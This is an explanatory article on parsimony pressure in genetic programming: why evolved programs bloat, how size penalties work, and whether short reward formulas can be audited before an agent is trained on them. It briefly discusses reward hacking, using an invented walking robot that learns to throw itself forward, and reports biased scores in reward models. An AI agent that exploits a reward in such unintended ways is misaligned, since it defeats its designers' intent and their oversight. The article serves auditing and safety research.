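# Parsimony pressure in genetic programming and the auditing of compact reward models

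## Reward functions, genetic programming and the purpose of an audit

Genetic programming (GP) searches for computer programs or formulas by imitating natural selection. A run starts with a population of random candidates, keeps the better ones as parents, and recombines and mutates them to make the next generation. Evolved programs tend to grow longer than their performance justifies. Parsimony pressure refers to selection rules that put longer programs at a disadvantage. These rules have mostly been used for ordinary data fitting, but they may also be useful in AI safety when the evolving formula is a reward function. A reward function assigns a number to a situation, an action or an answer, and a learning agent is trained to maximise that number. If the formula is short enough, a person might be able to check it before anyone trains an agent on it.

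A reward model is a reward function learned from data instead of written by hand. Today's reward models are mostly neural networks, and one for a small control task may have thousands of parameters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten open models, used to train language models, that have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The study scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models with similar training disagreed widely, and the models gave systematically low scores to words for several groups of people, including Jews and Black people, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful answers. Nine of the ten ranked in the top twenty of RewardBench, the usual leaderboard, so these problems were not apparent from a model's rank.

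Looking inside the network helps less than one might hope. The score of such a model is a linear function of its last internal state, so any score can be split exactly into a contribution from each component. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) did this for two models of 8 billion parameters, then swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer to see how far the score moved. The rank correlation between contribution and causal effect averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so the exact breakdown was no guide to which components mattered. A formula of a dozen symbols looks attractive by comparison, since it fits on one line and every term is visible. How much an auditor can learn from the formula depends on what a reward function does and where it came from.

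### Learning a reward from people

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, often with later rewards discounted, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The reward function scores only single steps, but the agent's eventual behavior depends on sums over many steps and on how the environment responds. A reader can therefore understand the reward for every step without knowing which policy has the highest expected return.

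Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that neural reward models can learn from comparisons on a practical scale. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and picked the better clip of each pair. Each pair with its recorded choice is a preference pair. The link from choices to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model:

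P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the total reward of clip A. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%, much as a gap in Elo points predicts the result of a chess game. Fitting the model means adjusting r to minimise the sum of −log P over the recorded choices. A choice adds 0.05 to that sum if the chosen clip leads by 3, and 3.05 if it trails by 3. In these experiments, the reward model was fitted while the agent trained. The agent produced new clips, people compared them, and their choices were used to update the reward model. With language models, the two clips are replaced by two answers to the same prompt, and each whole answer gets a single score.

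The formula depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding the same amount to the reward of every step changes no prediction as long as the clips have equal length. Christiano and colleagues simply rescaled their rewards to an average of zero. But that added amount may matter a great deal for an agent that can end an episode early. If the reward for every step is negative, the best policy may be to finish at once, and if it is positive, the best policy may be to prolong the episode. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that when runs of different lengths are possible from a state, even unlimited preferences generated from summed reward can fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies.

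Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge clips by summed reward. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, so its total is zero, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. Summed reward therefore favours the car that is about to crash. They propose using regret instead, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones, and in a grid-world task this predicted people's choices better. A learned formula that an auditor can easily read can still carry a mistaken assumption about what the people who supplied the data meant by their choices.

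Demonstrations are the other common source of data. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of finding a reward function that would make observed behaviour optimal. In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner looks for weights such that an agent maximising the sum would, on average, match the expert's feature totals. The answer is not unique. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every policy is optimal under it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large the ambiguity is under the standard models of how behaviour relates to reward, and how far a real demonstrator can depart from those models before the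 inference goes wrong.

Ng and Russell still wanted the reward because, in a line quoted by *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. For example, a reward of 1 at the exit of a maze replaces a table with a move for every square. But the fact that rewards are often shorter than policies doesn't ensure that the shortest reward compatible with the data is the intended one. The constant zero is compatible with any behavior, and it is about as short as a formula can be.

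### One generation of genetic programming

Ordinary regression starts from a form, such as a straight line, and fits the coefficients. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, looking for an expression whose predictions fit the observations and adjusting any free constants along the way. *DIGEST* (2026) summarizes GP's approach to this task as fitness-based selection, subtree crossover and mutation over a population of expressions. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) has an example in which readers can follow all of these operations by hand.

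The target is the function x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Formulas are built from the variable x, random constants and the four arithmetic operations. Each formula is a tree, with operations at the inner nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. Fitness, the score GP uses to select programs, is here the sum of the absolute errors at 21 values of x, so lower is better. The population in this example has four randomly generated members, while a real one would have hundreds or thousands.

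| Initial tree | What it computes | Nodes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 1 + (x × x) | x² + 1 | 5 | 11.0 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 3 | 17.98 |
| x × (−1 − (−2)) | x | 5 | 28.7 |

The next step is to choose parents. The most common method is tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and lets the best one breed. The book's run instead uses draws weighted by fitness, but tournaments of two can produce the parents used below, with x² + 1 beating the constant 2 and x + 1 beating x. Because only the ranking matters, a single outstanding program cannot dominate the next generation, and a mediocre one can still breed if it is compared with something worse.

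Subtree crossover picks a random node in each parent and replaces the subtree at one node with a copy of the subtree at the other. Suppose it picks the first x of the product in 1 + (x × x) and the plus sign in (x + 1) − 0. The subtree at the plus sign is x + 1, so the child is 1 + ((x + 1) × x), which equals x² + x + 1. Its error is zero and the run stops. Mutation takes a single parent, deletes a random subtree and grows a random replacement. If x ÷ x replaces the 2 in 2 + 0, for example, the tree computes the constant 1 and its error falls from 17.98 to 11.0. (The system defines division by zero as 1, so this holds even at x = 0.) Crossover typically produces around nine in ten of the offspring, and a run lasts for some tens of generations, with no guarantee of finding an exact solution.

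Program size is the number of nodes in the tree, counting operations, variables and constants. The winning child has seven nodes: two plus signs, a multiplication sign, x twice and 1 twice. Trees of different sizes can represent the same function. For example, the initial population contains x + 1 as a tree of five nodes instead of three, because it includes an unnecessary "− 0". Bloat occurs when trees keep growing without a matching gain in fitness, and parsimony pressure is meant to restrain it.

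Evolving a reward model this way requires a different fitness function, such as the Bradley-Terry loss on a set of preference pairs or the performance of agents trained on each candidate. Fitness determines which reward functions survive the search, and is separate from the reward that a surviving function outputs for the agent.

### What an audit has to establish

Take an invented reward for a walking robot, speed − 0.5 × energy, which has five nodes. Somebody has to decide whether to train on it, and would want answers to four questions:

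- Which inputs count, and does each one raise or lower the reward?
- What outputs are possible, including at extreme inputs?
- What is missing that ought to be there?
- What will an agent trained on it do?

A reader can tell from the formula within seconds that speed raises the reward, energy use lowers it, and the reward has no ceiling unless speed has one. Noticing what the formula omits, such as falling over or people in the way, requires knowledge of robots and their surroundings. The robot might learn to walk briskly, or it might learn to throw itself forward. The second would be reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Which behavior it learns depends on the robot's body, the simulator and the training algorithm, none of which appears in the formula.

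Current audits of reward models mostly measure how often the model ranks preference pairs correctly, without reading the reward function itself. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, criticise this practice for hiding systematic weaknesses. They test instead whether a model's confidence in the preferred answer degrades when realistic disturbances alter the material. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves a stricter limit by constructing four cases with identical reward functions and an identical audit sample, which differ only in the reference policy. Every score computed on the sample is the same in all four, but the effect on the outcome of optimisation changes sign. The proof is about benchmarks, but by inference the limit also applies to reading formulas, since the formulas in the four cases would be identical too.

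One way to evaluate a reward model is to train an agent with it and watch how the agent behaves. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, includes this method, but Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, explain why it is not enough on its own. Training takes a lot of computation in complex environments. If the agent does badly, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training. A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another with different dynamics, and testing it in all of them is seldom feasible.

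People often call a formula "interpretable" without saying which of these questions it helps with. Three more specific terms are useful. Syntactic simplicity is the shortness of the written formula. Simulatability, as Lipton (2016) uses the term in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is a person's ability to work through every calculation from the inputs to the output in reasonable time. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested it by showing people formulas such as (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14), with values for the variables, and asking which of four numbers was closest to the result. Decomposability is how well a person can understand the parts of a model and what each contributes. Virgolin and colleagues tested this by asking, for example, whether a formula stays bounded and defined as one variable moves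 through an interval.

Shortness and simulatability are clearly related. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes symbolic regression as a method that aims at simulatability through parsimonious expressions. Lipton argues that a large enough linear model or decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so a model's family does little to determine how transparent it is. Decomposability requires more than shortness, because the inputs must also mean something to the reader. Even when they do, the sign of a weight can mislead. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

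Finally, behavioural transparency is how well one can predict a reward function's outputs and the behaviour of an agent trained on it. It can be unrelated to how the formula looks. Jenner and Gleave use the fact that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, does not change how the reward ranks policies. In their grid world, adding such a term makes a reward of 1 on a single goal square hard to recognise, but the best policies stay the same. They caution that the term can make learning easier or harder, so the policy an actual algorithm finds may still differ.

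The evidence on whether parsimony pressure helps with any of this is uneven. Research on bloat goes back decades, and Poli and colleagues were already surveying theories and remedies in 2008. However, most work on controlling complexity in GP aimed to prevent overfitting rather than improve legibility, as Virgolin and colleagues noted in 2020. Little work combines GP with reward learning. Niekum, Barto and Spector published *Genetic programming for reward function search* in 2010, and *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) still cites it. Direct tests of how parsimony pressure affects an audit are even rarer, so much of the case has to be inferred from research on bloat control and reward learning, and should be marked as inference wherever it appears.

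## Why evolved programs grow and how parsimony pressure limits them

In the early 1990s, people running GP began to notice that the average program would stay about the same size for some generations and then start growing fast, usually without a matching rise in fitness. Poli and colleagues call the origin of this growth a mystery that lasted over a decade. Some growth is useful, because runs usually start from small random trees, which may be too small to fit the data. The rest is bloat, which slows runs because every extra node takes computation. Bloat also tends to produce formulas that are hard to read and do badly on new data.

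Evolved programs can grow very large if nothing limits them. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, ran GP for up to 100,000 generations on the 6-multiplexer, a logic problem in which two input bits select one of four others as the output. Some programs reached more than a hundred million nodes, although a lookup table for the same problem needs only 64 entries. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved programs to fit a polynomial for up to a million generations, and the programs grew to almost 400 million instructions.

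### Code that cannot affect the output

GP researchers often write programs with each operation in front of its arguments. In this notation (+ 4 (* 0 (+ x 9))) means 4 + 0 × (x + 9), which equals 4 for every x. The program has seven nodes, and three of them, the subtree (+ x 9), are inviable code. Crossover could replace that subtree with any other, even one with a million nodes, and the program would still output 4.

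The zero is not inviable, because replacing it with 1 would turn the program into x + 13. The broader term intron covers any subtree that has no effect on a program's fitness. The "− 0" in (x + 1) − 0 is an intron in this sense, although mutating it could change the output.

Simple algebra reduces the example to the constant 4, so this kind of length is not a problem for a reader with simplification software. Inviable code can also depend on a condition that is never true, and someone has to prove this before deleting the code.

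### Competing explanations of bloat

The first explanations of bloat focused on useless code. One was hitchhiking, in which a useless subtree spreads along with a useful one beside it because selection copies whole programs. This explains why useless code survives, but it's less clear why the code keeps growing.

One explanation for growth is that inviable code protects a program from crossover. In the seven-node program above, a random crossover point lands in the inviable part three times out of seven. If that part had 93 nodes instead of 3, the chance would be 93 in 97, and nearly every child would behave exactly like its parent. A random change to a decent program usually makes it worse, so programs with a lot of inviable code leave more children as good as themselves. Poli and colleagues describe a general version of this idea as the replication accuracy theory.

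Removal bias arises because useless code tends to lie low in the tree, in subtrees that are smaller than average. When crossover replaces one of these subtrees, the child keeps its parent's fitness, and the new subtree is on average bigger than the old one. Harmless crossovers therefore tend to add nodes.

In *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, Luke (2000) barred crossover from inviable code, so that it could not propagate, to test whether it was driving tree growth. The trees grew more, whereas they should have grown much less if inviable code were the cause. Luke argued that inviable code instead accumulates because trees are getting bigger.

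Other explanations don't depend on useless code. One is that there are more large programs than small ones. With the four arithmetic operations and the leaves x and 1, one can build 16 trees of three nodes, 256 of five nodes and 5,120 of seven. Beyond a certain size, the share of programs that compute any particular function becomes roughly constant, as Poli and colleagues illustrate with three-input logic circuits. Since the total number of programs grows exponentially with size, nearly all programs of a given fitness are long. A search that wanders among equally fit programs therefore tends to drift towards longer ones.

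Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, attributed bloat to the depth at which crossover or mutation changes a tree. A change far from the root is less likely to harm the child. Deep points occur mostly in large parents and usually have only small subtrees below them. Surviving children therefore tend to come from large parents and lose little code, so they are large too. Luke's explanation keeps the asymmetry in the removal bias theory but doesn't require the removed code to be useless.

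The most recent theory in Poli and colleagues' survey is crossover bias. Suppose crossover swaps an entire seven-node tree with a single leaf of another seven-node tree. The children have 1 node and 13 nodes, so the average is still 7, but one of the children is almost certainly worthless. Repeated crossover produces a great many tiny programs, balanced by fewer large ones. Tiny programs can rarely solve a problem of practical interest, so selection discards them and the average size of the survivors rises. The next round of crossover makes more tiny programs, which selection discards again.

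Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and Poli and colleagues say that no single theory is generally accepted. Langdon's very long runs didn't settle the question. In those runs, the distribution of tree sizes differed from the theoretical prediction, and growth seemed to approach a limit.

### How selection changes average size

Whatever its deeper cause, bloat must occur through the selection of parents. Standard subtree crossover adds as much code as it removes on average, so children have the same expected size as their parents. If the mean size of a population rises, larger programs must have had more than their share of offspring.

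Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, used this fact to work out how strong a size penalty should be. Let ℓ be the size of a program and f its fitness, with higher fitness being better, and let μ and f̄ be the population means of the two. Fitness-proportionate selection picks each program with a probability equal to its share of the total fitness. The expected size of a parent is then the mean of ℓ × f divided by f̄. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so:

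expected size of a parent = (μf̄ + Cov(ℓ, f)) / f̄ = μ + Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄

Mean program size should change by Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄ in one generation, where ℓ is a program's size, f is its fitness, and f̄ is the mean fitness. The covariance is the mean of (ℓ − μ)(f − f̄), where μ is the mean size, and it is positive if larger programs tend to be fitter. This is a case of Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes the average of any trait.

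Now replace f with the penalised fitness f − cℓ, where c is the price of one node. The covariance of size with penalised fitness is Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ), where Var(ℓ) is the variance of size. It is zero when:

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

With this coefficient, the expected mean size does not change. The coefficient c is the slope of the regression line of fitness on size, so selection depends on how much fitter a program is than expected for its size.

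An invented population of five programs shows the arithmetic. Their mean size is 15 and their mean fitness is 5.

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness − 0.26 × size | New chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 0.7 | 12.7% |
| 10 | 4 | 16% | 1.4 | 25.5% |
| 15 | 5 | 20% | 1.1 | 20.0% |
| 20 | 7 | 28% | 1.8 | 32.7% |
| 25 | 7 | 28% | 0.5 | 9.1% |

The covariance is (30 + 5 + 0 + 10 + 20) / 5 = 13, and the variance of size is 250 / 5 = 50. Without a penalty, mean size should rise by 13 / 5 = 2.6, from 15 to 17.6. A coefficient of 13 / 50 = 0.26 prevents this growth, and weighting the five sizes by the new chances gives a mean of 15. Most of the reduction in chances falls on the largest program, which is no fitter than the one with 20 nodes.

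The penalty lowers the average fitness of the chosen parents from 5.72 to 5.20, so selection makes less progress per generation. The result is also very sensitive to c. Expected size still rises to 17.3 at c = 0.1 and to 16.5 at 0.2. At 0.28 it falls to 13.75, but the parents' average fitness drops to 4.95, which is below the population's average. Poli and colleagues warn that if the coefficient is too small, the run still bloats wildly, and if it is too large, GP converges on tiny, useless programs. The range of good values in this example is narrow and would move in the next generation as the sizes and fitnesses changed, so Poli and McPhee recalculate c in every generation.

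A small change to the algebra makes mean program size follow a chosen path. To change the mean by d in the next generation, the coefficient must be (Cov(ℓ, f) − d × f̄) / (Var(ℓ) − d × μ). For growth from 15 to 16 in the example, this gives 8 / 35, or about 0.23. Poli and colleagues show runs of 500 generations on the 6-multiplexer in which mean size stayed at 150, rose by one node per generation, or followed a sine wave between 100 and 200. If the method only cancels the covariance, without a target, the mean can still drift a little, because each generation is a random sample and doesn't match its expected values exactly.

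"Parsimony" is a slightly misleading name. If the larger programs in a population tend to be less fit, the covariance is negative and so is c, so the method adds fitness for size to stop the average from shrinking. The method also controls only the average size, so the best program at the end of a run may be much larger than the mean. The derivation assumes fitness-proportionate selection, while most GP systems use tournaments. The optimisation software HeuristicLab implements a slightly more general form, for penalties proportional to a power of size. The coefficient becomes Cov(ℓ, f) / Cov(ℓ, ℓᵏ), which is the formula above when k = 1.

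The same equation may help explain the limit in Langdon's long runs. For tens and sometimes hundreds of generations, every program in the population computed the same function. If all the programs have the same fitness, the covariance between fitness and size is zero, and selection no longer raises the average size. This explanation is an inference from the equation, but it fits the idea that very large trees are almost immune to crossover.

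### The main forms of parsimony pressure

The covariant method is one way to set a linear penalty, and there are several other kinds of parsimony pressure. The next table shows each kind applied once to the same five programs. Each tournament draws two programs at random, possibly the same one twice, and either is equally likely to win an unresolved tie.

| Selection rule | Expected size of a parent | Expected fitness of a parent |
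|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportionate, no pressure | 17.6 | 5.72 |
| Fitness-proportionate, linear penalty of 0.26 | 15.0 | 5.20 |
| Fitness-proportionate, Tarpeian at a rate of one half | 15.1 | 5.06 |
| Tournament, no pressure | 18.8 | 6.04 |
| Tournament, linear penalty of 0.26 | 14.6 | 5.16 |
| Tournament, lexicographic | 18.6 | 6.04 |
| Tournament, lexicographic with three buckets | 18.2 | 5.96 |
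| Double tournament, smaller program always wins on size | 14.1 | 4.92 |
| Double tournament, smaller program wins 70% of the time | 17.2 | 5.65 |
| Tournament on Pareto layers | 13.0 | 4.60 |

These figures show what each rule does and where it can go wrong, but they cover only one generation of an invented population, so they don't establish which rule is best.

The **linear penalty** is the oldest and simplest method, and most implementations keep c constant throughout the run. Panait and Luke, in *Alternative Bloat Control Methods* (2004), object that it requires the experimenter to declare how much fitness one node is worth, when the fitness measure is usually ad hoc. In the search for x² + x + 1, the four initial programs included the constant 2, with three nodes and an error of 17.98, and x² + 1, with five nodes and an error of 11.0. A penalty of 1 per node keeps x² + 1 ahead, but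 any penalty above 3.49 per node puts the constant ahead.

A coefficient that works at the start of a run can also be too large later. If two programs have errors of 0.02 and 0.05 after forty generations, a penalty of 1 per node makes the worse one win even if it is only one node shorter. Panait and Luke describe this failure late in a run, when all programs in the population have about the same fitness and selection depends mainly on size.

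Fixed penalties are still used. *PGU-SGP* (2025), a system that evolves rules for scheduling trucks at a container terminal, includes program size multiplied by a penalty factor in its fitness function. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), which evolves new features for tables of data, tried six coefficients between 0.005 and 0.05 and kept the one with the lowest prediction error on a validation set. This is a sensible way to prevent overfitting, but it will choose a coefficient that permits a longer formula if that formula predicts slightly better. Anyone who wants formulas that people can read would have to choose the coefficient by another test.

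Under **lexicographic pressure**, the fitter of two programs always wins and size only breaks ties, so there is no need to set how much fitness to give up for a smaller program. The evolutionary computation library LEAP provides this rule and the linear penalty as its two remedies for bloat, according to its *Parsimony Pressure* page.

The lexicographic rule depends on ties in fitness. In the parity problem with five input bits, a program must report whether the number of 1s is even. It can get between 0 and 32 of the 32 possible inputs right, so in a population of 1,000 many programs tie. In symbolic regression, fitness is a continuous error, so nearly every program has a different value. Among the five programs in the table, only those of 20 and 25 nodes tie, so the rule reduces the expected size only from 18.8 to 18.6.

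Bucketing creates ties by sorting the population into buckets by fitness and treating all programs in a bucket as equally fit. With the buckets {2}, {4, 5} and {7, 7}, the ten-node program with a fitness of 4 now beats the fifteen-node program with a fitness of 5 because it is smaller. Somebody has to choose the number of buckets, and two programs with almost the same fitness can still fall on different sides of a boundary.

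**Double tournament** first holds several tournaments on size, then a final among the winners on fitness. It never adds fitness and size together, so the scale of the fitness measure doesn't matter. The results depend heavily on how strongly the size round favors small programs. In the example, a strict size round lets through so many small, poor programs that the average parent is less fit than the population average. Letting the smaller program win only 70% of the time keeps average parental fitness at 5.65, but size still grows. A related method, proportional tournament, uses a weighted coin toss to decide whether each tournament selects on size or fitness.

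Before evaluation, the **Tarpeian method** picks some of the larger-than-average programs at random and gives them a fitness of zero. This saves computation because GP never runs those programs, and large programs take the most computation to run. But the choice doesn't depend on how good a program is. With a rate of one half, the example population loses both of its best programs a quarter of the time. This would be much less of a problem in a population of thousands, with many near-copies of every good program. The rate plays the same role as the coefficient in the linear penalty, and *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming* (Poli, 2010) applies the size equation and Price's theorem to this method too.

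**Pareto selection.** One program dominates another if it is at least as good in both fitness and size and better in at least one of them. The Pareto front consists of the programs that no other program dominates. In the example, only the 25-node program is off the front, because the 20-node program is smaller and equally fit. The other four count as equally good, so a five-node program with a fitness of 2 is as likely to be selected as a 20-node program with a fitness of 7. This explains the low parental fitness in the last row of the table.

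Panait and Luke report mixed results from earlier work with Pareto methods, mainly because programs cluster at the two ends of the Pareto front, either fit and enormous or tiny and useless. One research group dealt with this by adding a preference for diversity. Panait and Luke mixed comparisons on fitness alone with comparisons on Pareto layers, where the first layer is the front, the second is the front of what remains, and so on. The Pareto approach is attractive to an auditor because it yields a range of formulas of different lengths instead of just one, though somebody then has to choose among them.

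Parsimony pressure can also be applied outside the choice of parents. In Panait and Luke's "waiting room", larger new programs wait longer before entering the population, so small ones spread sooner. "Death by size" selects parents on fitness but tends to remove large programs to make room for new ones. Panait and Luke found settings for the waiting room that worked on all four of their test problems, but none for death by size.

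### Limits on depth and size

The most common way to control bloat is a fixed cap on size or depth. This is not a form of parsimony pressure, because a program just under the cap is not penalized for its size. By convention, GP systems reject any child more than 17 levels deep and replace it with a copy of a parent. A tree of 17 levels can hold 131,071 nodes if every operation takes two arguments, so this cap does more to limit memory use than to keep programs readable.

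When GP replaces rejected children with their parents, the population fills up with programs close to the limit, because these produce the most rejected children and so are copied unchanged more often than others. Poli and colleagues report that depth limits produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth, while size limits produce long, stringy ones. They suggest giving the oversized child a fitness of zero, or repeating the crossover, instead of returning the parent. Their rule of thumb for setting the limit is to estimate the size of the smallest possible solution and add 50 to 200 percent.

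Some systems use a dynamic cap, which starts low and rises during the run only when a program that exceeds it is the best so far. Others change crossover and mutation. Size-fair crossover, for example, ensures that the new subtree is not much bigger than the one it replaces, and hoist mutation replaces a subtree with a part of itself.

### Luke and Panait's comparison

Because there are many methods and no agreed theory, the choice between them has to rest on experiments. In *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, Luke and Panait (2006) added nine bloat-control methods to the usual depth limit of 17 and ran them on four standard problems with populations of 1,000. The problems were the artificial ant, in which a program steers a simulated ant along a broken trail of food; the 11-bit multiplexer, a bigger version of the 6-multiplexer; five-bit parity; and symbolic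 regression.

Methods of this kind are hard to compare because a method can always produce smaller programs by giving up fitness. Panait and Luke (2004) counted one method as better than another only if its programs were significantly smaller and their fitness was not significantly worse. Their runs lasted 50 generations and continued even after finding a perfect solution.

The linear penalty unexpectedly performed best overall in the 2006 tests. Panait and Luke had raised sound objections to it two years earlier, but the problems they described evidently had less effect in practice than one might have feared, possibly because runs of 50 generations seldom reach the stage where all fitness values are nearly equal. The best settings came from tests on these four problems, so the same coefficient might not suit a fifth problem with a different fitness scale. For instance, if fitness were the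 total Bradley-Terry loss on 1,000 preference pairs, switching to the average loss would require a coefficient a thousand times smaller.

Plain lexicographic pressure failed on symbolic regression because exact ties were rare, so a program with very slightly lower error kept winning, however many nodes it had added. Fitting a reward formula to continuous data is also symbolic regression, so ties will seldom occur there either. If fitness is instead the number of preference pairs that a formula ranks correctly, ties will be common and the lexicographic rule can select the smaller formula more often.

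The experiment also combined every method it ranked with a depth limit, so the ranking doesn't show how the methods would perform without one. Luke and Panait report that a depth limit and a size penalty generally worked better together than either did alone.

Luke and Panait measured mean tree size over the whole run, which is the most important limitation of their results for auditing. An auditor usually reads only the best program from the final generation. An average of 40 nodes could come from a population that stayed at 40 or from one that grew steadily from 5 to 75, and the first would probably leave the auditor with a much shorter formula. Luke and Panait didn't examine whether anyone could read that final program, because they were studying the resources the search used and how well it worked.

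### Later theory and recent comparisons

Theorists have since proved some results about parsimony pressure, though only for very simple versions of GP, and *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) reviews them. Theorists usually study (1+1) GP, an algorithm that keeps a single program, inserts, deletes or substitutes nodes at random, and accepts the new version if it is no worse. With lexicographic pressure, a new version of equal fitness must also be no larger. Most of the test problems are artificial, and in the simplest ones fitness depends on which symbols a tree contains and in what order, so the tree is never run as a program.

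One of these problems is ORDER, with n variables. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) lists bounds on the expected time to solve it with one change per step. With lexicographic pressure, the time grows in proportion to the size of the initial tree plus n log n. Without it, the known upper bound is proportional to n times the largest size the tree reaches during the run. The second bound is only useful if something keeps the tree from growing too much, and the same paper develops bounds that don't need this condition. The comparison shows why bloat makes the search hard to analyse, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm is slower without pressure, because an upper bound may be far above the true time.

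Parsimony pressure can also do harm. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) constructs a problem, +c-Majority, on which lexicographic pressure obstructs the search. Progress depends on random drift through changes that don't improve fitness by themselves. Without pressure, a program can accumulate these changes until together they improve fitness, but lexicographic pressure suppresses the drift by favouring the smaller version at each step. The paper's remedy is a crossover that joins two whole parent trees, which lets the search make a large change at once. The paper acknowledges that its setting is far from practical GP, but a similar problem could plausibly arise in practice. A reward formula may need both a new condition and a new term before either is useful, and a rule that removes useless additions immediately could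 prevent the pair from forming.

*EvoSpeak* (2025), which uses language models to help people understand scheduling rules evolved by GP, similarly cautions that strong size control may reduce a population's diversity or discard useful building blocks too early. How much this matters is unclear. Langdon found no sign of building blocks in his long runs, but those runs had no size control and covered only one logic problem, so they are weak evidence about ordinary runs of fifty generations.

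*On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives a better-developed argument for the benefit of small programs on new data. It divides the possible gap between training and test error into two terms. The first grows with the logarithm of the number of tree structures available to the search. That number was 16, 256 and 5,120 for the small arithmetic trees counted earlier, so each extra pair of nodes makes it many times larger. Parsimony pressure steers the search towards smaller structures, which in effect reduces this term. The second term depends on how sensitive the predictions are to the constants in the formula, and keeping the formula short does not limit that sensitivity. For example, exp(20x) has only four nodes, but changing the 20 to 21 nearly triples its value at x = 1. A short reward formula may therefore depend heavily on a constant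 that the data determine only roughly.

Recent comparisons at least count the nodes in the final formula. *GESR* (2026) presents a symbolic regression system that changes formulas by "gene editing", and compares it with other methods on problems where every method explains more than 99.9% of the variance. Each method ran 20 times with formulas capped at a length of 80. On most datasets the system produced formulas with far fewer nodes on average than several mainstream methods, and it matched or beat the strongest competitor. Comparing size is fair here because the methods are almost equally accurate, and the result suggests that the way a system generates new formulas can affect length as much as a penalty does. But the comparison covers only problems that all the methods can solve almost perfectly. Human preferences are noisy, so a reward formula fitted to them will rarely be that accurate,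 and developers will still have to choose between a shorter formula and a more accurate one.

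## What program size says about readability

Parsimony pressure usually acts on the number of nodes because a computer can count them at almost no cost. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, note that researchers tend to measure interpretability by expression size as well, and they call this "a vague notion of interpretability". The problem is easy to see in two formulas that have nine nodes each:

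x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

sin(cos(sin(√(x₁ × x₂)))) + x₃

Most people could work out the sum in their heads. The other formula needs a calculator, and even with one it is hard to tell whether raising x₁ raises or lowers the result. A selection rule based only on size and fitness treats the two as equally simple.

### A survey on reading formulas

Virgolin and colleagues used an online survey to find out which features make a formula hard to read. They generated 1,000 random formulas as trees of depth four or less, using four variables, a few constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent got eight random multiple-choice questions, four on simulatability and four on decomposability, with four options per question. In addition to the kinds of question described earlier, the survey included some where respondents had to match a formula to its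 graph or decide whether it was ever zero or negative over an interval. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

In about 35 days, 334 people gave 2,672 answers. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same counts of nodes and operations, and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, a group with 75% correct answers and two thirds of the maximum confidence gets 50 points out of 100. After dropping groups with fewer than ten answers, they had 73 data points, to which they fitted a linear formula:

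score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × compositions

A composition applies one non-arithmetic operation, such as a sine or square root, directly to the result of another, as in sin(cos(x)).

The sum of five variables has nine nodes and four operations, so its score is 79.1 − 1.8 − 2.0 = 75.3. The other formula has six operations, and four of them are non-arithmetic and form a chain with three links. Its score is 79.1 − 1.8 − 3.0 − 13.6 − 13.5 = 47.2. (A later paper from the same group describes the last feature as the maximum length of a chain. Counting the four operations in the chain instead of the three links would give 42.7.)

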